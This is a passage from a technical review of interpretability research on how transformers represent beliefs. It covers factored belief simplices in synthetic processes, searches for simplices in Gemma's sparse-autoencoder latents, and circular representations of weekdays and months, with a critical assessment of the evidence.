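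A linear map takes the joint form to the factored form, because a = p₀₀ + p₀₁ and b = p₀₀ + p₁₀. It corresponds to viewing a regular tetrahedron along the line through the midpoints of two opposite edges, 00–11 and 01–10. From that angle, the outline is a square with those two edges as its diagonals. Each point of the square matches exactly one point on the curved surface, so the map loses no information for beliefs on that surface. Recovering the joint form requires multiplying a and b, which no linear map can do.

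Away from the surface, different beliefs can land on the same point of the square:

| Joint belief (00, 01, 10, 11) | Factored form (a, b) | What the observer knows |
|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5) | Nothing |
| (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | The processes are in the same state |
| (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | The processes are in different states |

Suppose both observers learn that the first process is in state 0. The observer in the second row then knows that the second process is too, while the observer in the first row is still undecided about it. The factored form is the same for both rows, and in the second row it loses exactly one bit of information.

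Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, compared how many dimensions the two forms need for any number of hidden parts. The joint form needs one fewer than the number of joint states. The factored form needs one fewer than the number of states in each part, summed over the parts. For N parts with three states each, this is 3ᴺ − 1 against 2N. Five parts need 242 dimensions in the joint form and 10 in the factored form. Seven parts need 14 in the factored form but 2,186 in the joint form, well over the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2.

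### When factoring loses nothing

A belief that starts on the curved surface can leave it. Suppose an observer considers all four joint states equally likely, then sees a token that appears only when both processes are in the same state. The belief jumps to (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5). The token has made the two processes correlated in the observer's belief, even if they have never influenced each other.

The condition that prevents this is conditional independence. The parts are conditionally independent if every token's matrix Tₓ is a Kronecker product, T₁ ⊗ T₂ ⊗ …, with one matrix for each part. Each entry of the joint matrix is then a number that depends only on the first part's move, times a number that depends only on the second part's, and so on. For two parts with beliefs η₁ and η₂, the update becomes

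(η₁ ⊗ η₂)(T₁ ⊗ T₂) = η₁T₁ ⊗ η₂T₂

so each belief changes by its own matrix and the result is again a product.

The same observer, with beliefs 0.8 and 0.5, sees a new token while neither process changes state. The token is four times as likely when the first process is in state 1 as when it is in state 0, and three times as likely when the second is in state 0 as when it is in state 1. These two effects multiply. Updating each belief separately gives 0.5 and 0.75. Updating the joint belief gives (0.375, 0.125, 0.375, 0.125), which is the product of the two separate beliefs.

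Shai and colleagues prove that under this condition a belief that starts as a product remains one, and that a linear map then converts it to the factored form without losing information. The processes can still influence each other, but only through the tokens. If the second process's behaviour depends on what the first emits, an observer who sees both outputs knows which rule the second is following.

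The theorem shows only that a network could factor its beliefs. The factored world hypothesis, which Shai and colleagues tested, is that transformers are biased toward doing so. It predicts that activations divide into perpendicular subspaces, one for each part, even when a larger representation would be more accurate. Each activation would then be a sum of points, one from each part's simplex. This fits the linear representation hypothesis, which requires features to combine by addition, but scaling a point within one simplex would still change its meaning.

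### An experiment with five hidden parts

The training data came from three copies of Mess3 and two of the Bloch Walk, the process whose beliefs lie in a disk. At each step, each copy of Mess3 emitted one of three sub-tokens and each copy of the Bloch Walk emitted one of four. Shai and colleagues gave each of the 3 · 3 · 3 · 4 · 4 = 432 combinations its own token, and a start marker brought the vocabulary to 433. The tokens themselves gave no sign of which ones shared a sub-token.

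A four-layer transformer was trained on sequences of eight tokens, and linear regression on its last layer recovered the shape of the belief about each part. The five shapes were three triangles with fractals and two disks. This doesn't settle whether the network stores the beliefs separately or jointly, because a linear map can recover the separate beliefs from the joint form too.

The number of dimensions is a better test. Joint beliefs for these processes vary in 242 dimensions, and capturing 95% of their variance takes 135 principal components. Factored beliefs need 10. The untrained network needed about 100, but this number fell below 10 early in training and then settled at 10 or 11.

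The main network's residual stream had 120 dimensions, too few to hold the full joint form. But networks with 480 dimensions had ample room for it and still used roughly as many dimensions as factoring predicts. Training on sequences of 33 or 101 tokens also made little difference.

Shai's team located each part's subspace by varying that part's sub-tokens while keeping the other four parts fixed. The five subspaces had 14 dimensions when counted separately and spanned 12 together, so they overlapped only slightly. Dimension counts can't show that subspaces are perpendicular, since two lines that meet at 30° also span two dimensions. The team also measured the angles and found that each part's two main directions became nearly perpendicular to those of the other parts during training.

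The separation begins in the token embeddings, the vectors with which the network first represents its input. The 432 embeddings varied mainly in about 12 dimensions. This is the number expected if each choice among three sub-tokens forms a triangle and each choice among four forms a tetrahedron, since three triangles of two dimensions and two tetrahedra of three dimensions give 3 · 2 + 2 · 3 = 12. The network had thus learned which tokens share a sub-token.

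The last layer may use few dimensions partly because of the output layer, whose scores are the logarithms of the token probabilities, up to a constant. For independent parts, each score is the sum of the logarithms for the five sub-tokens, and these sums vary in at most 12 dimensions. A network that predicts these data well therefore needs no more than 12 dimensions just before its output, whatever form its beliefs take earlier. The experiment can't fully separate the two explanations, because in these processes the belief about each part and the probabilities of its next sub-token determine each other. This argument doesn't explain the structure of the embeddings, which are at the other end of the network.

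### Dependent parts and noisy tokens

In a second experiment, the parts formed a chain in which one part's sub-token selected which version of the process the next part followed. One version of Mess3, for example, always leaves its current state. The states of the parts were now correlated across the data, but the parts remained conditionally independent. The network again settled at about 10 dimensions, and regression recovered all five shapes.

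A third experiment violated the condition by adding a noisy channel that, with probability ε, replaced the token with a random one. An observer who sees a token then doesn't know whether all five sub-tokens are genuine or none are. If later evidence contradicts what the token indicated about one part, the token was probably noise, and the observer should also discount what it indicated about the other parts.

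Suppose two processes have four equally likely joint states, and each token is the label of the true state half the time and a label chosen at random from all four otherwise. After a token for 00, the correct belief over 00, 01, 10 and 11 is (0.625, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125). Each process separately has a 0.75 probability of being in state 0, and multiplying the separate beliefs gives (0.5625, 0.1875, 0.1875, 0.0625). The factored form therefore gives 11 half its correct probability.

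Shai and colleagues trained networks with noise levels from 0 to 0.5. At every level, the activations first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At noise levels up to 0.05, they stayed close to the noise-free pattern. At 0.1 and above, they gradually spread into more dimensions as the networks learned the correlations. Even at 0.5, where half the tokens were random, the final distribution of variance looked more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

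They interpret this as an attractor, a solution that networks find quickly and leave only under sustained pressure from the loss. A more modest explanation also fits, which is that gradient descent may learn separate beliefs about the parts first because they provide most of the improvement in prediction, and learn the correlations later because they add less. Under both explanations, a network can have a factored representation for part of its training even though it makes predictions less accurate.

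The preference was weaker in recurrent networks. A recurrent network with 32 dimensions used about 10 of them, like the transformers, but one with 64 used about 16. LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control their memory, spread their activations more widely even at 32 dimensions. A recurrent network with 256 dimensions had enough for the joint form but still came much closer to the factored form.

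### Agents that influence each other

In the chain of parts, influence ran in one direction. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to loops, in which each of two agents responds to what the other has just done. Each agent is a small automaton with a few memory states. The transformer receives both agents' actions as one stream of tokens, but not their memory states.

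An observer's belief about such a loop also stays a product if it starts as one. Since one agent has to move first, the belief about the other agent must include the action that agent has chosen but not yet shown. For an agent with three states and a partner with two states and two actions, the joint form needs 3 · 2 · 2 − 1 = 11 dimensions, while the factored form needs 2 for the first agent and 3 for its partner.

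Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two streams of output can be described as two agents in a loop. A factored description is therefore always available, and we can't learn anything about a process just from the fact that it has one. The factored description reduces the number of dimensions only when the agents are small.

Transformers were trained on several loops. In one that paired Mess3 with a two-state process, linear probes recovered the beliefs about both agents almost perfectly. But in a version with the agents' roles exchanged, probes on the untrained network already explained at least 83% of the variance. With sequences of only eight tokens, a good fit is weak evidence of learning, though training reduced the remaining error by a factor of at least 40.

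In a more informative test, they replaced the belief about one agent in the last layer's activation with the belief from a different sequence, and left the belief about the other agent alone. If the network uses the two beliefs separately, its output should match the exact prediction for this new pair. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between having no effect and matching that prediction. Mixing the old and new beliefs in different proportions moved the output to intermediate predictions, as the theory requires.

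They built the edit by fitting a map from beliefs to activations rather than using the probes, which run from activations to beliefs, because the probes sometimes relied on directions with little variance and little effect on the output. Emneby, Yocum and Allen had found the same problem in the original Mess3 network.

The interventions failed in two loops that included another two-state process, the simple nonunifilar source. In one loop, the edits closed 74% and 90% of the gap for the two agents. In the second, one edit closed 69% of the gap, and the other moved the output further from the target. Overlap between the two agents' subspaces doesn't explain the failures, because the edits worked well in other loops with similar overlap. Ehrlich and colleagues do not identify the cause. Like the interventions on the original Mess3 network, all the edits were made just before the output, so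 they test only the next prediction.

The test of the savings with more agents used a version of the game of telephone, in which each agent passes its output to the next around a ring. With N agents of three states and three actions each, the joint form allows 9ᴺ − 1 dimensions and the factored form allows 8N. With three to five agents, the number of components in the network was within one of the number for factored beliefs. The exact joint beliefs needed 19, 52 and 124 components to reach 95% of their variance, 2.5 to 11 times as many.

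Hiding one agent's actions from the data had the opposite effect. The observer must then sum over the possible missing actions, and a sum of products is usually not a product. For example, the midpoint between 00 and 11 lies off the curved surface. In the loop that Ehrlich's team built to test this, the exact beliefs rose from 8 dimensions to about 22. The trained networks rose from an average of 16 to 27 or 28. The networks' increase appeared in all ten comparisons at the 95% level, but there was no consistent difference at 80%.

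### From synthetic worlds to language

Researchers built these worlds themselves, so they could calculate both candidate geometries before looking at a network, and the results could have contradicted the factored world hypothesis. Nobody can do this for a language model trained on ordinary text, because nobody knows what the parts are or how many there are. Regression also needs the correct beliefs as its target, and varying one part at a time requires control over the process that generates the data. A process can have more than one factored description, and Ehrlich and colleagues don't know which one a transformer would learn.

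Counting principal components would be less reliable as well, because features in superposition can outnumber the dimensions that PCA finds.

Shai and colleagues argue that large models must be under extreme pressure to factor, since a joint representation of everything in their training data could never fit in them. This is a good reason to doubt that they use the full joint form, but it doesn't show that their beliefs divide cleanly into independent parts. In the five-part experiments, every token carried information about every part, but a sentence mentions only a few of the people and events that shaped it. Text is therefore more like the loops with hidden actions, where exact prediction required tracking correlations.

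## The search for probability simplices in pretrained language models

Regression can't find a model's beliefs about ordinary text, because nobody knows the hidden states behind it. Jerpelea (2026) points out in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* that people wouldn't need language models if they could write English down as a set of hidden Markov models. Some researchers therefore feed a model data whose hidden states they chose. Others search the activations for simplices and then try to work out what the corners mean.

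### Known hidden states

A pretrained model can learn a new process from its prompt alone. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters ("F Q V F ...") generated by 40 HMMs. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Over the last 5,000 letters, linear probes recovered the belief states with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99 at the best layer.

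Each probe had only 1,000 training positions for up to 4,096 dimensions, so it could fit almost any target on those positions. The scores come from the other 4,000 positions, where probes for shuffled beliefs failed. Another control used letters drawn independently, so there was no hidden state to track. For three of the four HMM families, probes could still read much of the belief that the last 20 letters would have implied under the original process. Part of the high score therefore reflects a general memory of recent tokens, as in the untrained transformers of earlier experiments. In most cases, probes scored higher on sequences from the real process.

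Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief in the activations at the last ten positions. In the last third of the layers, this moved the output roughly to the predictions that the new belief implies, while inserting an unrelated belief did not. Next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so the edit may have worked only by changing the part of the belief that determines those probabilities. It is still unknown whether the models use the rest of the belief to predict later tokens.

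Jerpelea used text that looks more natural. The language model Gemma-2-2B generated ordinary documents while an intervention pushed its activations at each token along one of eight unrelated SAE directions. The hidden state was the choice of direction, which stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on this text without giving it the hidden states.

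An observer who knew the whole generating process could identify the current state 76% of the time. A linear readout from the small transformer was correct 58% of the time, and its R² for the belief was 0.49. For a second transformer, trained on text where the state could jump to any of the other seven, the R² was 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the R² therefore comes from recognising each state's effects on the text, and only a small part comes from learning which states tend to follow which.

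The eight states also had a slight ring structure. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, using only tokens before the first change of state to exclude traces of a previous state. A circle in the ring's order explained 38% of the variation between the averages, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. If the averages formed a regular simplex, every order would explain 2/7, or 29%, so the ring is a mild distortion of a simplex.

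### Finding corners without labels

The search for corners in language data predates the work on belief states. In *Shape of Elephant*, Tikhonov (2021) claimed that GloVe and fastText word embeddings form a high-dimensional simplex, with corners for topics such as food, sport and religion. When he projected the words onto the plane through any three corners, an average of 98% fell inside the triangle. But his method discarded candidate corners if too many words fell outside their triangles, which partly guaranteed a high percentage.

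Archetypal analysis, which Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman introduced in 1994, makes the search more systematic. It looks for K extreme points, called archetypes, and approximates every data point as a mixture of them:

xᵢ ≈ aᵢ₁z₁ + … + aᵢ_K z_K

The weights aᵢₖ work like barycentric coordinates. Each archetype zₖ must be a weighted average of data points, which keeps it within the range of the data. For numbers spread between 2 and 10, the two archetypes are 2 and 10, and the number 4 has weights 0.75 and 0.25. A clustering method would instead place its two centres at typical values inside the range.

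Archetypal analysis will fit a triangle to any data, including data with no hidden states. If two SAE directions are never active together and each varies in strength from 0 to 1, the activations lie on two segments that meet at the origin. These are only two ordinary linear features, but a triangle with corners at the origin and the two far ends fits them perfectly, so a good fit is only a reason to test further.

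### Thirteen candidates in Gemma

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B for simplices. He started from a public SAE with 16,384 latents (dictionary entries).

The pipeline first sorts the latents into clusters whose directions lie close to a shared low-dimensional subspace. Levinson ran it once with 512 clusters and once with 768. For each cluster, he ran the model on web text and kept only that cluster's contribution to the activation:

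x = f₁d₁ + … + f_m d_m

Here dᵢ is the direction of the cluster's latent i and fᵢ is its strength on the current token. He then fitted AANet, a neural network version of archetypal analysis, with two to seven corners, and looked for the number beyond which extra corners barely reduced the error. AANet can bend the simplex to fit the data, so its triangles need not be flat in activation space. He excluded simplices with two corners because a line segment is no different from a linear feature.

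He first tested the method on a synthetic process with five hidden parts, like the one Shai and colleagues had used. The pipeline found a separate cluster for each of the five parts. The R² between the clusters and the true beliefs ranged from 0.31 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.61. This is a partial success, and the figures come from the best of many settings. On natural text, nobody can choose the best setting this way, because the true beliefs are unknown.

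In Gemma, the search produced 13 candidates, 11 with three corners and two with four. The paper doesn't identify the two tetrahedra, and its summary lists three corner descriptions for every candidate. For comparison, Levinson divided the latents into random clusters with the same range of sizes. Only three of these clusters passed the same geometric screening.

### The tiling artefact

A cluster can look like a simplex without representing mixtures. Suppose one latent responds to informal text, another to neutral text and a third to formal text. They can span a triangle, but they only divide one scale into three regions. Levinson calls this a tiling artefact. The triangle's coordinates should predict the next token better than the most relevant latent does if the cluster represents a real mixture, but only as well as that latent if the cluster is a tiling artefact.

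To test this, he took the 50 tokens whose predicted log-probabilities varied most in each cluster. For each token, he fitted one linear model to the barycentric coordinates and a separate one to each latent, and compared the coordinates with the best latent. He did this separately for passages near the corners and passages in the interior. Five of the 13 candidates passed at least one of the two tests:

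| Cluster | Suggested meaning of the corners | Tokens won by coordinates near corners | Tokens won in the interior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | Content words, function words, specialised vocabulary | 100% | 100% |
| 512_229 | Simple syntax, formal text, complex syntax | 100% | 58% |
| 512_471 | Simple, formal third-person, instructional text | 0% | 84% |
| 512_504 | Function words, nouns, predicates | 0% | 100% |
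| 768_596 | Third, first and second person | 98% | 16% |

The paper is inconsistent about whether any null cluster passed the interior test. The caption of its results table says one did, but the table's rows show that no null cluster won on any token in that test. The abstract and discussion also report no passes, so the caption is probably wrong.

Even so, three null clusters are too few for a strong comparison. If null clusters were as likely to pass as candidates, there would still be a 29% chance that none of the five clusters that passed, out of 16, was a null cluster. The null clusters also have 17, 47 and 51 latents, while the candidates have 4 to 26. The test is harder for a larger cluster, because its coordinates have to beat the best of more latents.

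The coordinates can also do better than a single latent on the test when no passage is a mixture. Near the corners, the coordinates can identify all three groups of passages, while a single latent may identify only one. Suppose the groups are equally large and a token's log-probability is 1 below average in one, average in another and 1 above average in the third. The coordinates then explain all of the variation, while a latent that is active only in the highest group explains 75%.

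Interior passages avoid this problem, but a triangle's coordinates still contain two independent numbers, while each latent provides only one. Two ordinary features that matter equally would each explain half of the variation and together explain all of it. A stricter test would compare the coordinates with a linear model that uses all the cluster's latents.

Levinson raises a similar concern about 512_181, the cluster with the clearest result. Its coordinates explained 61% of the variation near the corners and 24% in the interior, compared with 54% and 16% for the best latent. But its 26 latents may combine several overlapping distinctions rather than one mixture, and its corners were hard to label consistently.

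In the only other cluster to pass both tests, 512_229, a single latent supplies practically all of the activation at two of the three corners, according to the paper's appendix. Those two corners must therefore lie on almost the same line from the origin and differ mainly in the strength of that latent, so they don't seem to represent two separate hidden states.

### Grammatical person and the phantom corner

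Levinson also tried to steer the model from one corner to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a description of each corner from example texts. Another language model then judged whether the steered text matched the description of the target corner. Eight of the 13 candidates had at least two corners whose descriptions the judge could recognise well enough for this experiment.

Cluster 768_596 had the highest score, 0.419. The best null cluster scored 0.358, which is higher than the scores of the other seven candidates, so a positive score is not good evidence of a simplex. Each reported score is the best of nine combinations of steering method and strength, which raises the scores of both real and null clusters.

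The corners of 768_596 supposedly represent third-person, first-person and second-person text. Levinson calls the second-person corner a phantom, because the judge recognised only 7% of the unsteered examples from it. Of the 10,536 passages near the three corners, 8,258 were near this one, so the corner probably represents a common default rather than a distinct state. Steering worked between the first-person and third-person corners, with success rates of 0.667 in one direction and 0.429 in the other. The causal evidence therefore supports only the edge between those two corners, and Levinson had excluded edges from the search.

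In the interior, where a mixture should matter most, the coordinates of 768_596 explained none of the variation, while the best latent explained 9%. The first-, second- and third-person labels for the corners are also doubtful. A different latent dominates each corner, and automatic descriptions link the first-person latent to charities, the second-person latent to conversational phrases and the third-person latent to programming terms. These latents may still have grammatical person in common, but three loosely related features would look much the same.

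Levinson presents the results as preliminary evidence. They cover one layer of one model, the effects are modest, and no dataset labels each passage with its correct mixture. Without such labels, a successful prediction can show that a cluster carries useful information, but not that its coordinates are the probabilities of hidden states.

### Beliefs about a continuous quantity

A belief about a quantity that can take any value would need a simplex with a corner for every value. *The Shape of Beliefs* studied such a case in Llama-3.2-1B, whose vocabulary has a token for every whole number from 0 to 999. It prompted the model with lists of numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions roughly matched that distribution.

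When the mean varied from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation stayed at 100, the activations formed a curve. They formed another when the standard deviation varied and the mean stayed the same. These curves are consistent with the beliefs of an observer who has seen many numbers and is nearly certain of the mean. The observer's belief stays close to a corner of the simplex, and as the mean changes, it moves from one corner to the next without crossing the interior.

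The interior contains different beliefs. An observer who thinks the mean is either 300 or 700, with equal probability, predicts numbers with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of about 224, while one who knows that the mean is 500 predicts the same average with a standard deviation of 100.

Steering activations in a straight line from the average for 300 towards the average for 700 brought the mean of the predictions to 500 but made them much too broad. Steering along the fitted curve kept the standard deviation closer to 100.

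Normal distributions don't by themselves require a curved path. Averaging the log-probabilities of two normal distributions with means 300 and 700 and standard deviation 100 gives, after normalisation, exactly the normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. So a straight path would produce the right intermediate predictions if the log-probabilities were a linear function of the activation, up to a constant, and the model's predictions were exactly normal. But Llama rescales the activation before the output layer, which can bend the path, and its predictions are only approximately normal.

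The model's own activations left the curve when the prompt switched abruptly from 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300 to numbers with a mean of 700. The predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predictions became broader and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The mean and standard deviation also don't combine as simply as the beliefs about independent processes did, because adding the curve for one to the curve for the other doesn't reproduce the surface on which both vary. These results come only from lists of numbers, where researchers know the correct distribution.

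### Sums of mixtures in a vision model

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, proposed that an activation can be the sum of several mixtures. They studied DINOv2, an image model trained without labels that represents each small patch of an image as a vector. The vector for a patch of a rabbit might combine a mixture of animal archetypes, a mixture of colours and a mixture of textures. The possible mixtures of each kind form a polytope, and the vector would be the sum of one point from each polytope.

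The set of all such sums is a Minkowski sum, so Fel and colleagues call this the Minkowski representation hypothesis. For example, two perpendicular segments sum to a rectangle, and a triangle and a segment perpendicular to it sum to a prism. Factored beliefs have the same form, with one simplex for each process. Ordinary linear features whose strengths have an upper limit also have this form, since each contributes a segment. The hypothesis therefore differs from the linear representation hypothesis mainly when a polytope has three or more corners.

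Part of the argument rests on how attention works. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors from the patches, so its output lies in the polytope spanned by those vectors. The layer then adds the outputs of its heads. This is true of any standard transformer, whatever it has learned. But the corners are computed from the current image and can change from one image to the next, so the argument doesn't show that a model has fixed archetypes for rabbits or for brown.

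Archetypal analysis with about ten archetypes per image reconstructed the patches as accurately as an SAE with 32,000 directions. The comparison favours archetypal analysis because it fits new archetypes to every image, while the SAE uses one dictionary for all of them. The result still shows that the patches of a single image vary in only a few ways.

Fel and colleagues also found that straight lines between patches quickly moved away from the real activations, while paths through neighbouring patches stayed close. This only weakly supports the hypothesis, because a Minkowski sum of convex polytopes is convex, so it contains every straight line between its points. The result fits the hypothesis only if the patches leave much of the sum empty or draw on different sets of polytopes, as the hypothesis allows. A curved manifold would give the same result. The paper describes its evidence as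 preliminary and compatible with other geometries.

Even knowing the exact shape of the activations might not reveal the archetypes. A regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of two triangles, one upside down, but also of three line segments. The same activations could therefore represent two mixtures of three options each or three ordinary features. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to find out which parts the model added together.

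## Circles for days and months

Language models represent weekdays and months as points on circles. Like the hexagon, a circle can be described in more than one way. Because it lies in a plane, two directions are enough to describe any point on it, so it could be treated as two ordinary features. Engels and colleagues proposed criteria for when that description is misleading. They also tested whether models use the circles to answer questions about dates, and later work disputes part of their findings.

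### Irreducible features

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a vector to every input on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

- The groups are statistically independent, which makes the feature separable. The latitude and longitude of place names are a possible example.
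- The feature is a mixture, in which b is zero on a fixed share of the inputs. The breed of a dog is an example if each breed has its own direction, because any one breed's coordinate is zero for all the other dogs.

A feature that no rotation and shift can split in either way is irreducible. Under this definition, a tetrahedron whose corners stand for four exclusive categories is reducible. A continuous circle is irreducible because its horizontal coordinate narrows the vertical one to two values, so the two are never independent, and because a straight line meets the circle in at most two points.

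The seven weekdays are a less clear case. A line through two corners of a heptagon contains two sevenths of the points, so the strict definition would count the weekdays as a mixture. Engels and colleagues therefore measure how reducible a feature is. The separability index is the mutual information between the two coordinates (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other), minimized over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a thin band around a line. The band's half-width is a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from the line.

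For a perfect heptagon the mixture index is 2/7, or 29%. For a simplex with seven corners it is 6/7, or 86%, because a flat slice can contain six of the corners. An irreducible feature should have a low mixture index and a high separability index. Both indices are purely statistical, as the paper acknowledges, and don't depend on what the model does with the feature.

### The search through sparse autoencoders

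An SAE tends to split a circle among many directions, because with only two, both would have to be active at most points. Neighbouring directions have high cosine similarity, so grouping similar directions can recover the circle.

Engels and colleagues grouped SAE directions in this way and kept only one cluster's contribution to each activation, as Levinson later did in his search for simplices. They used public SAEs for GPT-2 and trained their own for layers 8, 16 and 24 of Mistral 7B. They found circles of weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, each in the right order, and circles of weekdays and months in Mistral. They had no SAE for Llama 3 8B, so they found the circles by applying PCA to its activations on questions about dates.

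Engels and colleagues had picked out the GPT-2 circles by eye before scoring them. Among 1,000 clusters, the two indices together ranked the weekdays 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Combining the indices another way put the months 105th. The scores can therefore narrow a search, but someone still has to look at the candidates. The search also turned up few other interpretable shapes, and they don't know whether models contain few of them or the method misses them.

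The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components. The first component measures intensity, which also sets the circle's radius, so the figure resembles a cone. This fits Olah's requirement that a curved feature must be able to shrink towards zero without changing its meaning.

### Why word statistics produce circles

A circle of months can arise in a model that does no calendar arithmetic. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word embeddings, which learn only from word co-occurrences. Training these embeddings approximately finds the leading eigenvectors of a matrix M. The entry for words i and j is about log(Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ)), which measures how much more often the two words occur together than by chance.

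Suppose that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are, so that January and March have the same entry as August and October. The matrix for the twelve months is then circulant, which means that each row is the row above it shifted by one place. Let c_d be the entry for months that are d months apart. Take a vector whose value for month m is cos(30°·km), a wave that completes k cycles a year. When M multiplies this vector, the months d steps before and after month m together contribute

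c_d[cos(30°·k(m+d)) + cos(30°·k(m−d))] = 2c_d cos(30°·kd) · cos(30°·km).

The result is the original wave times a number that doesn't depend on m, so the wave is an eigenvector. The same holds for sin(30°·km). Adding up all the distances gives the eigenvalue that the two waves share:

λ_k = c₀ + 2[c₁cos(30°·k) + c₂cos(60°·k) + … + c₅cos(150°·k)] + c₆cos(180°·k)

If the entry halves with each month of distance (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/64), the eigenvalues are as follows. The constant wave, k = 0, is missing because centring the data removes it.

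| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Number of waves | Share of the variation between months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 2 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 2 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 2 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.36 | 2 | 8% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 1 | 4% |

The first two principal components of the month vectors are therefore cos(30°·m) and sin(30°·m), and plotting one against the other gives a circle in calendar order. This two-dimensional plot leaves out the faster waves, which account for more than half of the variation in this example. The circle appears in the first two components because neighbouring months have more in common than distant ones. If all pairs of months were equally similar, the vectors would form a regular simplex.

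Karkada and colleagues found that, in Wikipedia, the entries for months depend mainly on the distance between the months and fall off roughly exponentially. The predicted shapes matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of a large language model. Their proofs cover only the word embeddings. A language model also adapts to context, which matters for an ambiguous word like "May". When the prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer.

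Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes only from sentences that mention several months. They took a co-occurrence matrix for 25,000 words from Wikipedia, deleted the entries for pairs of months and computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months (without "May") still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their vectors came close to the deleted entries.

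Other words supply the missing information. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. In the paper's model, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while deleting the month pairs changes only 144 entries, so the deletion has little effect when many words are seasonal.

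### Circles and clusters in superposition

The networks that Prieto and colleagues trained also have to compress their inputs, and the number of hidden dimensions affects how they arrange features. In one experiment, twelve features were correlated in a cycle, as months are. A network with a ReLU arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six hidden dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in antipodal pairs, which also occur in the toy model without correlations. With twelve, it gave each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others.

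They found a similar effect in networks that compressed lists of 10,000 words from Wikipedia passages. With 200 hidden dimensions, related words such as verbs, names and sports terms formed clusters. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but they returned when training penalised large weights.

The penalty has this effect because filtering out interference with a ReLU takes much more weight than projecting the words onto their 200 main directions of variation. Filtering requires a vector of length about 1 for every word, so the squared lengths add up to about 10,000, while the projection needs a total of only 200. The projection places correlated words close together, so they help to reconstruct each other. One network could barely reconstruct the word "Beatles" on its own, but it explained more than half of the word's variation in real passages, where related words accompanied it.

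Neither word embeddings nor these compression networks do arithmetic with months. A circle in a language model could therefore be a by-product of word statistics, and the model might never use it as a circle. However, Prieto and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition with data in which no two numbers were correlated, and it still arranged the numbers in circles. They attribute these circles to the computation, which needs the values of the sines and cosines.

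### Adding by rotation

If Monday is at 0° on a circle and each following day is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°, further on, then Friday is at 205.7°. Moving four days ahead rotates this by another 205.7° to 411.4°, which is the same direction as 51.4°, where Tuesday is. On a number line that starts with Monday at 0, Friday would be 4 and four days later would be 8, so the network would need another step to subtract 7.

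If the number of days is always the same, a fixed linear map can do the rotation. A question can ask about any number of days, however, so the angle B of the rotation varies along with the angle A of the starting day. The new coordinates are

cos(A+B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A+B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

In the example, A and B are both 205.7°, with a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of −0.43. The formulas give 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62 and 0.39 + 0.39 = 0.78, which are Tuesday's coordinates, so Tuesday's vector has the largest dot product with the result. A purely linear network can't compute these formulas because they multiply values from the two inputs together.

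Small transformers trained only on modular addition compute in this way. Engels and colleagues credit the discovery to Nanda et al. and Zhong et al. (2023), who described two algorithms called the clock and the pizza. The clock algorithm uses the products above, while the pizza algorithm starts from the sum of the two vectors, which lies on a line through the centre at the angle (A+B)/2.

Prieto and colleagues kept the sine and cosine directions in their own modular-addition network and replaced the rest of the space, more than 90% of its dimensions, with its average. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 94%. Removing the sine and cosine directions instead reduced it to 3%, so this network's accuracy depends almost entirely on the circles.

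### Interventions on weekday questions

Engels and colleagues tested whether language models use their circles by asking questions such as "Two days from Monday is". There were 49 questions about weekdays (seven days with seven intervals) and 144 about months (twelve months with twelve intervals). Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 weekday questions and 125 month questions, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 8 and 10, about as many as it would get by guessing (7 and 12), so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it. Neither of the larger models could solve the same problems when they were written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

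The researchers intervened on the activation at the day or month token. A linear probe, fitted to the first five principal components, mapped each activation to the ideal point on a circle for its day or month. To change Monday to Thursday, for example, the researchers set the probe's two coordinates to Thursday's ideal point. They replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions, which removed any other trace of Monday. They didn't copy anything from a real Thursday activation, so any change in the answer must have come from the two coordinates.

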